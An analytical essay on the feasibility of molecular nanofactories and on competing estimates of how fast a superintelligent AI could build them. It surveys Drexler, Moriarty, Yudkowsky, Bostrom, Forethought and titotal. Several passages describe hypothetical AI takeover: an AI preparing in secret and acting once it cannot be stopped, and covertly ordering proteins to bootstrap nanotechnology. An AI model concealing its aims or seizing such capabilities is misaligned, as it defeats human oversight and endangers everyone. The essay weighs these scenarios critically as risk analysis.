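Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves single molecules with scanning probe microscopes, examined the proposals as an experimenter who might try them. In late 2004 he wrote to Chris Phoenix, the nanofactory designer, about Freitas's proposed method for making the first diamond-building tool. *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* (Jones, 2004) introduced the letter, and the correspondence grew to 56 pages.

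Freitas proposed to fix a tool molecule to a surface and grow a diamond crystal shaped like an upside-down pyramid over it as a handle. Moriarty replied that experimenters had grown diamond from seed molecules before, but the work Freitas cited hadn't produced that shape. Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had a second option, to lower a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and let the two bond. Freitas considered this inferior because it gave poor control over the position, angle and number of attached molecules. Moriarty objected that a tool with a poorly controlled position was no basis for atomically precise chemistry.

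Even a good tool would have to work repeatedly. Moriarty described a seven-step sequence in which the machine would have to swap tips, find the same atomic site again and recharge its tips. In the second *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* post, he warned that a 20% success rate in a simulation was a bad sign for an experiment. At that rate, the chance of placing ten pairs of carbon atoms in a row is about one in ten million. A machine that could detect a failure and try again would need only about five attempts per placement on average, provided that failed attempts left the surface undamaged. Later calculations were more encouraging, although in 2008 Freitas and Merkle still expected only moderate reliability at room temperature.

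Moriarty also revived a version of the fat fingers problem. One reaction in *Nanosystems* brings two tools to the same site at right angles, and he argued that even tips rounded to a radius of one nanometre would obstruct each other. One reply in the same discussion was that Drexler was describing a mature technology with much finer tools, so the limits of present-day tips weren't relevant. That is a fair defence of the reaction as a long-term possibility, but it doesn't help anyone build the first machine, which has to be built with existing tools.

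Jones complained that proponents answered each failure with "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". Trying another reaction is normal research, and one failed scheme doesn't discredit the rest. But a design that works with only a few materials, though easier to defend, is much less capable than a machine that can make almost anything. Drexler had written in 1986 that assemblers would use almost any of the reactive molecules chemists use. By the time of this exchange, he was calling the "universal assembler" a straw man when critics attacked it.

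In *Nanotechnology*, his introduction to the Nottingham debate, Moriarty (2005) called computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms and molecules "demonstrably valid". But he said *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry for particular materials, which he compared to a computer's machine language. Nobody had yet used mechanical force alone to pull one hydrogen atom off a surface, the most basic step in the book's proposal. Forrest had cited a 1999 experiment in which researchers picked up carbon monoxide molecules and bonded them to iron atoms, but Moriarty answered that it used an electric current and ran at 13 kelvin.

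Hall told the Nottingham audience that he knew of no "showstopper", meaning a fact proving that the machines couldn't work. Peter Feibelman, a physicist in the audience, replied that there were "no showstarters" either. His complaint was justified in 2005, but experiments published in 2025 and 2026 are directly relevant to it.

### The National Research Council's verdict

The National Research Council's 2006 review came close to Moriarty's position. The committee accepted that people could calculate how such systems might perform, but found that their range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also found that no one could reliably predict which line of research might produce systems much more capable than living ones.

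All four quantities matter for converting an asteroid. The range of reactions determines whether a site can make all of its own parts, and the error rate determines whether the copies work. Speed limits the doubling time, and efficiency determines how much waste heat the machines must shed. A forecast of conversion within weeks needs good values for all four, and in 2006 the committee didn't think anyone could say what those values would be.

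### Could designed machines greatly outperform cells?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that cells are far from the limit of what molecular machines could do. Proteins are chains that stay folded largely through weak attractions, which he compares to static cling. Diamond is held together throughout by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. At room temperature, breaking a carbon-carbon bond takes about 140 times the thermal energy *kT*, while breaking a single weak contact in a folded protein often takes only a few times *kT*. Yudkowsky concludes that designed machines could be much stronger than cells and tear through them easily. He thinks evolution never produced such machines because it proceeds by small mutations, which more easily lead to structures held together by weak forces.

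Writing as titotal, a computational physicist argues in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that the case for diamond machines undersells biology. The backbone of a protein is itself covalent, which is why a protein can often refold after heat has unfolded it. Enzymes also need to be flexible to work. Titotal agrees that diamond is stronger than protein but doubts that machines made of it would work in practice.

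Strength would help a machine survive heat or cut through a cell, but it doesn't make the machine copy itself faster. Weak bonds are useful to a replicator because it can make, break and correct them with little energy. Mistakes in strong bonds tend to be permanent because the bonds are harder to undo.

Critics who know the chemistry argue that building diamond near room temperature requires highly reactive ingredients that would destroy any enzyme, so the work has to happen in a vacuum. A microscopic machine would struggle to maintain one, because gas would leak in whenever it took in material. Without liquid, its loose internal parts would stick together. Tiny metal parts would corrode quickly in air or water, and a machine sealed inside a diamond shell would have no easy way to open the shell to divide. These critics also argue that a rigid arm can't detect whether a reaction has happened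 unless its tool changes shape as an enzyme does, and that a machine with enzymes, and ribosomes to make them, would already be a living cell and wouldn't need the arms.

These are good objections to a free-living robot competing with bacteria in soil or blood. They are weaker against a fixed factory, which doesn't need to divide, can bring in electricity through its walls, and could hold its parts on rigid mounts instead of letting them float loose. Defenders also suggest combining biology, for cheap bulk growth, with dry machinery, for products that cells can't make. Freitas and Merkle quote a similar objection by the scientist Viola Vogel, who wrote in 2001 that a robot able to move through space, recognise a complex chemical environment and copy itself would remain "the fabric of dreams". A nanofactory needs only to copy itself, although the mines that supply it on an asteroid would need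 some of the other abilities.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physical limits of brains and computers, claims that biology is already near those limits. Some parts of cells fit his claim. Jones told the Nottingham audience that ATP synthase converts energy with more than 95% efficiency, so no replacement could do that job with much less energy. But biology is much less efficient at collecting sunlight, which an industry spreading across an asteroid would depend on heavily. Crops typically convert about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them into plant matter, while ordinary solar panels turn more than 20% into electricity.

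The comparison with bacteria also matters less in space than on Earth. No known organism can grow on bare rock in a vacuum, so a designed replicator on an asteroid would have no competitors. It could work more slowly and less efficiently than a bacterium and still convert the asteroid, though not within weeks.

### Impossible, lifelike or unproven

Nobody has shown that molecular factories are impossible. Smalley came closest to claiming a general proof, but his finger argument applied to a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed. Jones expected the programme to fail, but wrote in the comments on his six challenges that there was no proof it wouldn't work. In a later interview, the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, he called it "very much more difficult" than many of Drexler's followers thought.

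The view that working machines will have to resemble life has better support, at least for machines in warm water. If it also holds in space, a site on an asteroid would need heated, pressurised tanks of liquid as well as mines and refineries. The site could still copy itself, so conversion would eventually be possible, but each doubling would probably take longer than people expect of molecular machinery.

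On the evidence, such machines are best described as unproven. Proponents object that critics demand proof while nobody funds the experiments that could provide it. Jones replied that, as a referee, he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but award $2 million for preliminary studies. He also noted that several hundred scientists had taken up DNA nanotechnology without a grand programme behind it, because they judged it promising, while very few had chosen Drexler's approach.

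The low level of interest is some evidence that the work is hard, since these scientists knew the field and were free to try. It is weaker evidence about what is physically possible, because researchers also avoid projects that might produce nothing for decades and hurt their careers. A superintelligence would not have that concern, but it would start without the measurements that researchers lack.

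## The case that a superintelligence would build them almost at once

Some writers think the missing measurements would hardly slow a superintelligence down, because they expect it to work out most of what it needs by thinking and get the rest from a few well-chosen experiments. They give durations from 15 minutes to a month, but most of these durations are not estimates of how long it would take to invent the machines.

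### Drexler's thousand-second replicator

The best-known estimate of replication time comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), the popular book in which Drexler introduced the assembler. He imagines a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he allows about a million atoms for each of several arms and roughly 100 million for a simple computer. With tape readers and chemical processors, the total stays below 150 million, which he rounds up to a billion to leave a wide margin of error. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

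Drexler gave two reasons to expect assemblers to work this fast. The fastest enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second. An assembler's arm would also be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so it could move back and forth about fifty million times as often. For an arm that small, a million movements a second would be as slow as a person moving an arm once a minute.

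If a replicator and all its descendants each made a copy every 1,000 seconds, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, giving more than 68 billion machines. The first replicator working alone would make 36 copies in that time. If supplies never ran out, the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, because growing from a ton to the mass of the Earth takes about 72 more doublings, or 20 hours.

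Drexler used the bottle to show how exponential growth works, and he said the chemicals would run out long before then. His 1,000 seconds is the doubling time of a machine that already exists and has processed materials and energy on hand, so it includes no time for invention or mining. Retellings were looser. In 1987, the home-computer magazine COMPUTE! described replicators that built their offspring from "air or mud" and outweighed the solar system after a couple of days.

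### A week from protein folding to nanotechnology

Drexler's example starts with a finished replicator. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described one way a superintelligence might build its first one. The AI learns to design proteins for specified jobs, orders the corresponding molecules from commercial laboratories, and has someone combine them. The proteins form a crude machine that works in liquid and follows instructions, as a ribosome does. The AI uses that machine to build a better one, and repeats this until it has molecular nanotechnology.

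Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week from when the AI could first solve the protein folding problem. That estimate covers only development, and excludes the time the AI would need to reach that starting point and the time to convert asteroids or planets afterwards. He wrote that an AI with molecular nanotechnology could potentially rearrange the solar system unopposed, but he didn't say how long that would take.

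He supposed that the AI might think a million times faster than a person, which would give it more than 19,000 years of thought in a week. Deliveries, however, would be no faster. The quickest laboratories he mentioned promised a 72-hour turnaround, which allows two rounds of orders in a week, so the designs would have to work on the first or second attempt.

Yudkowsky presented the scenario as just one he had thought of, and he expected a smarter mind to find a better route. In his account, the AI needs "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world on a large scale at a speed closer to its own. He thought molecular nanotechnology met this need because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of precise, identical parts.

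### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reprinted Yudkowsky's scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought it to a much larger audience. Bostrom treats technology research as one of six "superpowers" an AI might have. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, lists the others as intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking and economic productivity. An AI has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined at that kind of task. An AI with the research superpower would therefore, by definition, develop technology faster than all the world's scientists together, though by an unspecified margin.

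In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an initial AI, which improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent, prepares in secret, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. These four phases have no timetable. Elsewhere Bostrom has described an intelligence explosion that takes weeks or even hours, but that is the time the AI needs to become superintelligent. He said only that technologies such as advanced molecular manufacturing could follow quickly.

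Gregor Betz (2017) restated the book's argument as explicit premises in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. One premise is that a superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to take control of any resource on Earth, and nanotechnology matters mainly to the physical means.

### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's takeover story avoids assuming that the AI can do general atom-by-atom manufacturing. The case for nanotechnology appears in the online supplement, mainly in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*.

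Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with Drexler's kind of technology could make tiny factories that run on sunlight and air and double in number every hour. They consider an hour conservative, because some organisms reproduce faster. They say the factories could then join into larger structures such as power plants.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a calculation that Freitas published in 2000, in which micron-sized machines consume the entire biosphere in less than three days. Freitas believed that replicators could work no faster. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because he assumed that radiation shielding would make up most of each machine's mass, and lighter machines would have less to copy. His assumption followed from one in *Nanosystems*, that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. But other numbers in the calculation err on the side of faster replication,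 so the two treat three days as a middling estimate. They suggest that the physical minimum might be three hours or thirty days, but is "almost surely not three years".

Growing from one micron-sized machine to the mass of all living things takes about 100 doublings, or roughly four days at one doubling an hour. A thirty-day minimum for this growth works out to about seven hours per doubling, and a three-hour minimum to less than two minutes, which is about nine times faster than Drexler's replicator.

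The biosphere would also be much easier to convert than a planet. All life on Earth has less than a billionth of the planet's mass, and it consists largely of the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen that such machines would need.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the engineering mostly a cognitive challenge and don't expect testing to take very long, but they give no figure for development time. Their phrase "mere months" refers to the head start that would let the first AI with the technology destroy its rivals.

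| Source | Duration | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler (1986) | 1,000 seconds | Doubling time of a fully supplied replicator |
| Drexler (1986) | Under two days | Growth from one replicator to the Earth's mass, with unlimited supplies |
| Yudkowsky | About a week | From solving protein folding to molecular nanotechnology |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One hour | Doubling time of microscopic factories |
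| Yudkowsky and Soares | Three hours to thirty days | Possible minimum time for one replicator's descendants to consume the biosphere |

Yudkowsky's week is the only development time in the table, and he offered it as a guess about an imagined scenario.

### The argument as premises

The case for rapid development depends on five claims:

1. A superintelligence would think thousands or millions of times faster than people do.
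2. It could replace most experiments with theory and simulation, and speed up the rest.
3. Existing biology would supply its first tools.
4. Molecule-sized machines work very quickly, so each generation of tools could soon build the next.
5. Once the AI had such machines, it would no longer need to wait for anyone else's factories, deliveries or workers.

Each of the five claims removes a different source of delay. If all of them are true, a few short waits make up almost all of the development time. A false claim would leave its delay in place, even if the other four were true.

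### Fast thought and slow experiments

Another page of the supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, argues that current hardware would allow thought at 10,000 times human speed. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if reproducing each firing took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares intend this as a statement about what is physically possible, and they don't claim to know how many operations simulating a whole neuron would take.

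The forum thread *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* disputes that switching speed measures thinking speed. One contributor estimates that 2024 fabrication technology could produce hardware that runs an AI up to about a million times faster than a human, but that it would be very expensive. The contributor argues that without such hardware, an escaped AI would run far too slowly to matter. Current language models typically write tens or hundreds of times faster than a person types, which supports a large speed advantage, but one far smaller than 10,000 times.

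The exact multiple matters less for development time than one might expect. A three-day wait for a delivery would add three days to the project whether the AI ran at 10,000 times human speed, where the wait would feel like 82 years, or at a million times, where it would feel like more than 8,000 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

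They argue that an AI could also reduce the time spent on laboratory work. It might find the answer in old data, or replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. It might order one bacterium with the genes to make many drugs instead of ordering each drug separately from a laboratory. It could also skip a test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is correct.

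Proponents' main historical example is general relativity, which astronomers tested during an eclipse in 1919, more than three years after Einstein completed it. Mercury's orbit had already given strong evidence for the theory, so a careful reasoner could have accepted it without waiting for the eclipse. Proponents also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods and mapped most of the genome in the final two years. Both examples support the claim that intelligence can reduce waiting. But the genome project still took thirteen years, and the evidence from Mercury relied on measurements that astronomers had already made.

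The share of the project that can be unavoidable waiting depends on how long the project would take people. If they would need fifty years, an AI could finish in a week only if such waiting made up no more than about one part in 2,600 of that time. Critics expect experiments and industrial work to take up a much larger share. Nobody has tested that expectation on anything resembling a molecular factory.

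### Biology as the first toolkit

The premise about biology has gained the most support. When Yudkowsky wrote his draft in 2006, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence was a famous unsolved problem. Physics-based programs could calculate the effects of small changes to known molecules but couldn't adequately predict folding from scratch. *AI makes huge progress predicting how proteins fold*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, says the problem "seemed impossibly hard" before deep learning.

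Protein structure prediction and protein design have both advanced without a superintelligence. In 2020, AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the structures of many proteins with high accuracy. Students can now learn to design proteins from scratch from a LibreTexts chapter, *Predicting Structure from Sequence and Sequence from Structure Function*, using RFDiffusion to generate a shape and ProteinMPNN to find an amino acid sequence that fits it. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry honoured work on both prediction and design (Wolfram, 2025).

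As the Foresight Institute recounts in *Protein folding is a quantum transition*, Drexler argued in 1981 that designing a protein to fold in a planned way would be much easier than predicting how a natural one folds. An engineer can choose a sequence that folds reliably, whereas a biologist has to explain whatever evolution produced. Researchers later designed a completely new protein, which the institute took as vindication.

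Yudkowsky counted his one week from the point when proteins could be designed to perform chosen jobs together in a complex chemical system, which is harder than predicting or designing a shape. These results don't meet that condition, so the absence of nanotechnology a week after AlphaFold2 doesn't refute his timing, but the results don't confirm it either.

Current tools also stay close to ordinary biology. Wolfram notes that Meta's folding model accepts only 20 of the more than 500 known natural amino acids. AlphaFold2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures worked out by experimenters over decades. Its success shows that AI can replace many further experiments once a great deal of data is available. Nobody has collected comparable data on building diamond with positioned tools.

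The AI would also have to get from proteins to stronger machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ribosomes make enzymes, and enzymes help make bone and wood, so proteins can already direct the construction of other materials. They think genes could almost certainly encode, directly or through intermediate tools, tiny arms that move individual atoms. Evolution would be unlikely to find such an arm because an incomplete one has no use. The arm might not have to be very large. *Nanosystems* sketched a manipulator with millions of atoms, and a later design for it needed only 2,596.

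Bone and wood are good evidence that proteins can produce hard materials, but cells make both in water, without placing atoms one at a time. No one has yet used designed proteins to build a programmable machine that then builds stronger ones. Yudkowsky's one-week timeline requires several generations of such machines.

### Fast machines without outside help

Biologists had measured the speed of natural molecular machines long before anyone used it in arguments about superintelligence. Besides Drexler's enzymes, Yudkowsky and Soares cite kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and takes up to 200 steps a second. They also cite algae, which are solar-powered, self-copying factories about a micron across. Many strains double in number in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain does so in just over two hours.

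These examples show that small machines can move and react quickly. They are weaker evidence that a machine could make almost anything at a million operations a second, because a fast enzyme repeats the same reaction and doesn't have to change tools. Copying a whole machine also takes far longer than a single step, as the algae show.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that advanced replicators would not need a supply chain. Trees build wood largely from carbon in the air, so a designed machine on Earth could do something similar, powered by sunlight. The AI would then no longer need the couriers and laboratories it had depended on at first. Nobody has tested whether a designed replicator could work this way. An asteroid has no air, so replicators there would still depend on a mine and refinery.

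### Any design that works

Yudkowsky and Soares think their argument holds even if one of these designs fails. They illustrate this with an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed in 1998, a hollow sphere of diamond or corundum a micron wide. He calculated that its walls could withstand 100,000 atmospheres. Filled to only 1,000 atmospheres, it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours.

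They think this exact design plausibly wouldn't work and very likely isn't the best one. But someone can doubt this design and still accept that some artificial cell could greatly outperform a natural one. Every early flying machine failed, even though aeroplanes were possible. If physics allows a result and the AI will accept any method of achieving it, only one method has to work.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly argues that people can draw conclusions about what a superintelligence would achieve without knowing exactly how it would do it. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the exact technologies in the last chapter of their takeover story are speculative. They find it easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics than to predict how.

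Having many possible routes helps most if they fail for different reasons. A thousand independent routes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, would give about a 63% chance that at least one works. If they all depend on the same missing measurements, the chance could be much lower, and every route might have to wait for the same experiments.

Having many routes also makes eventual success more likely, but it doesn't show that any of them is fast. Yudkowsky's estimate of a week assumes one particular route, with specific deliveries and chemical steps, and finding a replacement for a blocked step could take years. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this and keep their main conclusion, because they believe humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if nothing as powerful as nanotechnology were possible. But a forecast that the AI would convert an asteroid within weeks depends on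 replicators that are both quick to invent and quick to copy themselves.

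## The case that years of experiment and industry come first

Some people who accept that molecular nanotechnology is possible still expect it to take years to develop, even with a superintelligence working on it. They think the AI would have to run long series of experiments, and perhaps build a lot of new equipment, before it could make its first replicator. In their view, faster thinking would shorten that work but wouldn't eliminate it.

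### Robot factories before nanofactories

Forethought expects an industrial expansion to start after AI has begun to take over intellectual work, and to move more slowly at first. Companies have extensive records of how people write documents and software, but data on physical work is expensive to collect. A company can also run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, whereas making millions of robots would take years, even with a perfected design.

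The expansion begins with AI directing human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch each task and advise them as they worked. Forethought guesses that better workers could double physical output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold.

People can only work so efficiently, so further growth depends on robot factories that can copy themselves. Nanotechnology comes last, once large machines are building about as fast as they can. Smaller machines have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can take in material more quickly.

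This explains why nanotechnology would eventually be useful to a fully automated industry, but not why it would have to wait for robot factories. A laboratory might develop it while the factories still had plenty of room to improve. Forethought allows for this, and says growth could be faster from the start if AI quickly developed advanced nanotechnology without expanding industry first. A better reason to expect robot factories first is that some research may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments.

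Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, expects nanotechnology much sooner. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, she imagines a vast population of superhuman AI agents and writes that "a year or two into this process" they will likely develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology. The first robot factories in Forethought's forecast would double about once a year, so they could double only once or twice in that time. Cotra's forecast therefore seems to require the agents to develop nanotechnology with roughly the laboratories and factories that exist at the start.

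Cotra told Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that people's views on AI risk closely follow how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. Experts' expectations differ by a factor of about 1,000.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of progress in less than a decade, but this is an average over all fields. They say a century of progress could fit into a decade even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. They expect slower gains wherever experiments are slow or expensive. Nanotechnology depends on both simulation and difficult experiments, so it could lag well behind the average.

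### Titotal's search for experiments

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines how far mechanosynthesis research had got. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to demonstrate diamond mechanosynthesis, use it to assemble complex structures, and run many assembly operations in parallel, all by 2023. It hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Titotal found only theoretical or computational work on the collaboration's publication list. The list included about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, plus book chapters and patent applications. Only one experimental team had joined the collaboration, led by Philip Moriarty, the physicist who had criticised the proposals in 2004.

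Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the relevant diamond surface atom by atom, and without an image an experimenter can't tell whether a tip has placed anything. The team moved to silicon, where it used a tip to operate a mechanical switch on the surface, though this added no atoms. Years of calculations about how tips would react with diamond had not shown that the surface would be so hard to image.

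Titotal called the research "fairly dead" and guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it was possible at all. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* gives advanced nanotechnology only a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI, and predicts a long period of development with clear warning signs. To fit 60 years of work into Cotra's year or two, an AI would have to speed up the whole project, including the laboratory work, by 30 to 60 times.

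Several readers objected that the essay was mostly about human researchers. They had a point, since titotal had limited the detailed discussion of AI to the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion. The 60-year guess is therefore not a forecast for a superintelligence. Titotal answered that the physical difficulties of making a thing are the natural evidence about whether any inventor could make it. That is true, but one can't infer from a problem's difficulty how quickly a much better researcher would solve it.

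Titotal pointed out that good quantum chemistry simulations can take days or weeks, even on supercomputers. One reader replied that an AI could easily wait that long. Another argued that AI workers as able as a talented doctoral student could do almost unlimited theoretical work and might also improve the methods. These replies greatly weaken the claim that slow calculations would hold an AI back, but they don't address the need for experiments.

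Others suggested starting from biology, as Drexler had. Titotal doubted that a flexible protein machine would hold a tip better than a computer-controlled microscope does, or would stop two tips from bonding to each other. The collaboration's calculations had shown that its carbon-placing tips would fuse if they met. An AI could avoid that problem by keeping the tips apart or choosing different chemistry, but it would then have to test the new arrangement.

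The verdict "fairly dead" was already too strong in 2023, because some of the work had moved into private companies. *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a conference announcement, mentions Nanofactory Corporation, which was active by 2008 and which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 have since made that verdict out of date, and they also weaken titotal's suggestion that the first placement steps had proved too hard. They have not produced a working nanofactory, so the essay's larger doubts about building one remain.

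### Where calculation falls short

Titotal argued that better theory would not remove the need for experiments, because nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for systems of useful size. The computation needed for an exact solution generally grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations.

Density functional theory, the method Freitas and Merkle used for their diamond reactions, takes relatively little computing time. That time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the size of a system multiplies it by eight. Moving from a cluster of 100 atoms to Drexler's minimal assembler, with 20 million, would multiply it by about 8 × 10^15. For coupled cluster theory, a more accurate standard method, computing time in the usual form grows with the seventh power of the number of atoms, so doubling the system multiplies it by 128.

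A designer can avoid most of this cost by calculating only the few hundred atoms around a reaction in detail and treating the rest of the machine as a stiff solid. The errors in the calculation are harder to avoid. The rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross:

> rate ∝ exp(−*E* ÷ *kT*)
>
> where *E* is the height of the barrier

Reaction barriers calculated with density functional theory are commonly off by 0.1 electronvolts or more. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted rate by a factor of nearly 50, and an error of 0.2 changes it by more than 2,000. With the larger error, an unwanted reaction predicted to spoil one operation in 100 million might instead spoil one in 44,000. Designers can leave wide margins, as exploratory engineering recommends, but these rule out many reactions that would have worked.

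The collaboration's own work includes conflicting predictions. In one simulation, a germanium tip placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond failed four times out of five. A later, more advanced simulation succeeded every time. Titotal found the later result suspicious because the atoms ended up in a higher-energy state, though a reader suggested that the atoms' vibrations might explain this. An experiment could settle the disagreement, but a third simulation might not.

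Machine learning has made simulation much faster since titotal wrote. In 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. A model trained on such data can predict the results of new calculations about 10,000 times faster than running them in full.

A gain of that size matters a great deal for simulating a machine in motion. Atoms vibrate so quickly that a simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. If a machine performs a million operations a second, each operation takes a microsecond, or a billion steps, and each step depends on the one before. If a step took a minute to calculate, simulating one operation would take 1,900 years. With a model 10,000 times faster, the same simulation would take ten weeks.

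A learned model also reproduces the errors in the calculations it was trained on. It is least reliable in situations unlike its training data, such as a strained, half-built diamond surface next to a highly reactive tip. An AI could use the model to discard thousands of bad designs before building anything, but it would still have to test the rest in a laboratory. The results would help it improve the model, so it would probably need fewer tests as the project went on.

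### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Extra researchers can shorten a project by running many experiments at once, but not when the design of each experiment depends on the result of the last one. Titotal notes that much of practical engineering is working out what went wrong with the previous attempt, and that the cause may be as mundane as a colleague contaminating the samples.

If an AI needed no time to think, the time it took to develop the technology would be the number of experimental rounds that had to happen in order, multiplied by the length of each round.

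| Rounds in sequence | One day each | One week each | One month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| 100 | 3 months | 1.9 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 19 years | 83 years |

Yudkowsky's one-week scenario leaves time for about two rounds of experiments, while Cotra's year or two would allow 50 to 100 rounds of a week each. Nobody seems to have published a count of the rounds a molecular factory would need, so both sides are relying on intuition for the most important number.

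MacAskill and Moorhouse think abundant AI reasoning would make each round of experiments far more informative, because it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the best experiments and analysing the data. Companies could also move workers into laboratories to run more experiments at once, and later replace them with robots. Their rough model allows for physical delays by requiring ten times as much AI research effort. That makes sense if extra thinking can make up for slow experiments, but not when a reaction takes a week to test and has to succeed before anyone can design the next part.

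One critic of the fast scenario argues that a new kind of molecular machinery would require measurements on the molecules it would use, just as particle physicists need accelerators because no amount of data from ordinary energies shows what happens at very high ones. This comparison is too strict, because the same quantum mechanics governs familiar and unfamiliar molecules, so existing data does help. But the accuracy required is so high that general knowledge probably wouldn't be enough.

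The AI would also lack the best tools for testing its designs. Suppose it wanted to confirm that a tip fails no more than once in 100 million operations, the error rate Drexler thought a minimal assembler could tolerate. A microscope performing one operation a minute would take 190 years to make 100 million attempts. An assembler arm performing a million a second would take less than two minutes, but the AI would still be trying to build that arm. A thousand microscopes could do the test in ten weeks, but somebody would first have to make suitable microscopes and prepare the tips for them.

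An AI could save time by using more equipment, but industry would have to make it. The AI could also design a first machine that detected its mistakes and tried again, so that it could work with a much higher error rate. A crude machine of that kind might then run the tests for a better one. Whether this takes months or decades depends largely on how crude the first useful machine can be.

### What AI has done in laboratories so far

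The closest tests of how much experimentation an AI can skip come from biology. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets, with little human involvement after the initial instructions. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the designs worked overall, with rates for individual targets ranging from zero to 90%. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets.

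At a success rate of 20%, an AI that ordered ten different protein designs in a single round would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one that worked, if the results were independent. This is good evidence that AI can replace a long search with a small batch of tests. But the AI didn't know in advance which designs would work, and for one target none did. Making a protein that sticks to something is also much easier than making one that builds a machine.

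A month later, Anthropic announced a discovery in which an AI seemed to do more of the research itself. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a system of enzymes and repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic says Claude found it with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

About 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for closer study. One copy noticed a string of short repeats beside such a gene in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

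Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They made the system and confirmed that the repeats produce short RNA molecules, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. The headline goes too far in calling the system a gene-editing tool, because Anthropic says nobody yet knows what it does. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the results. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and that Anthropic claimed only the recognition of the wider system as new.

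Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then disputed how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. In *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, from the Russian news site The Insider, Mestre said he had found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group had identified the associated RNA more than a year before the announcement. The group had used the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic said Claude had located by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

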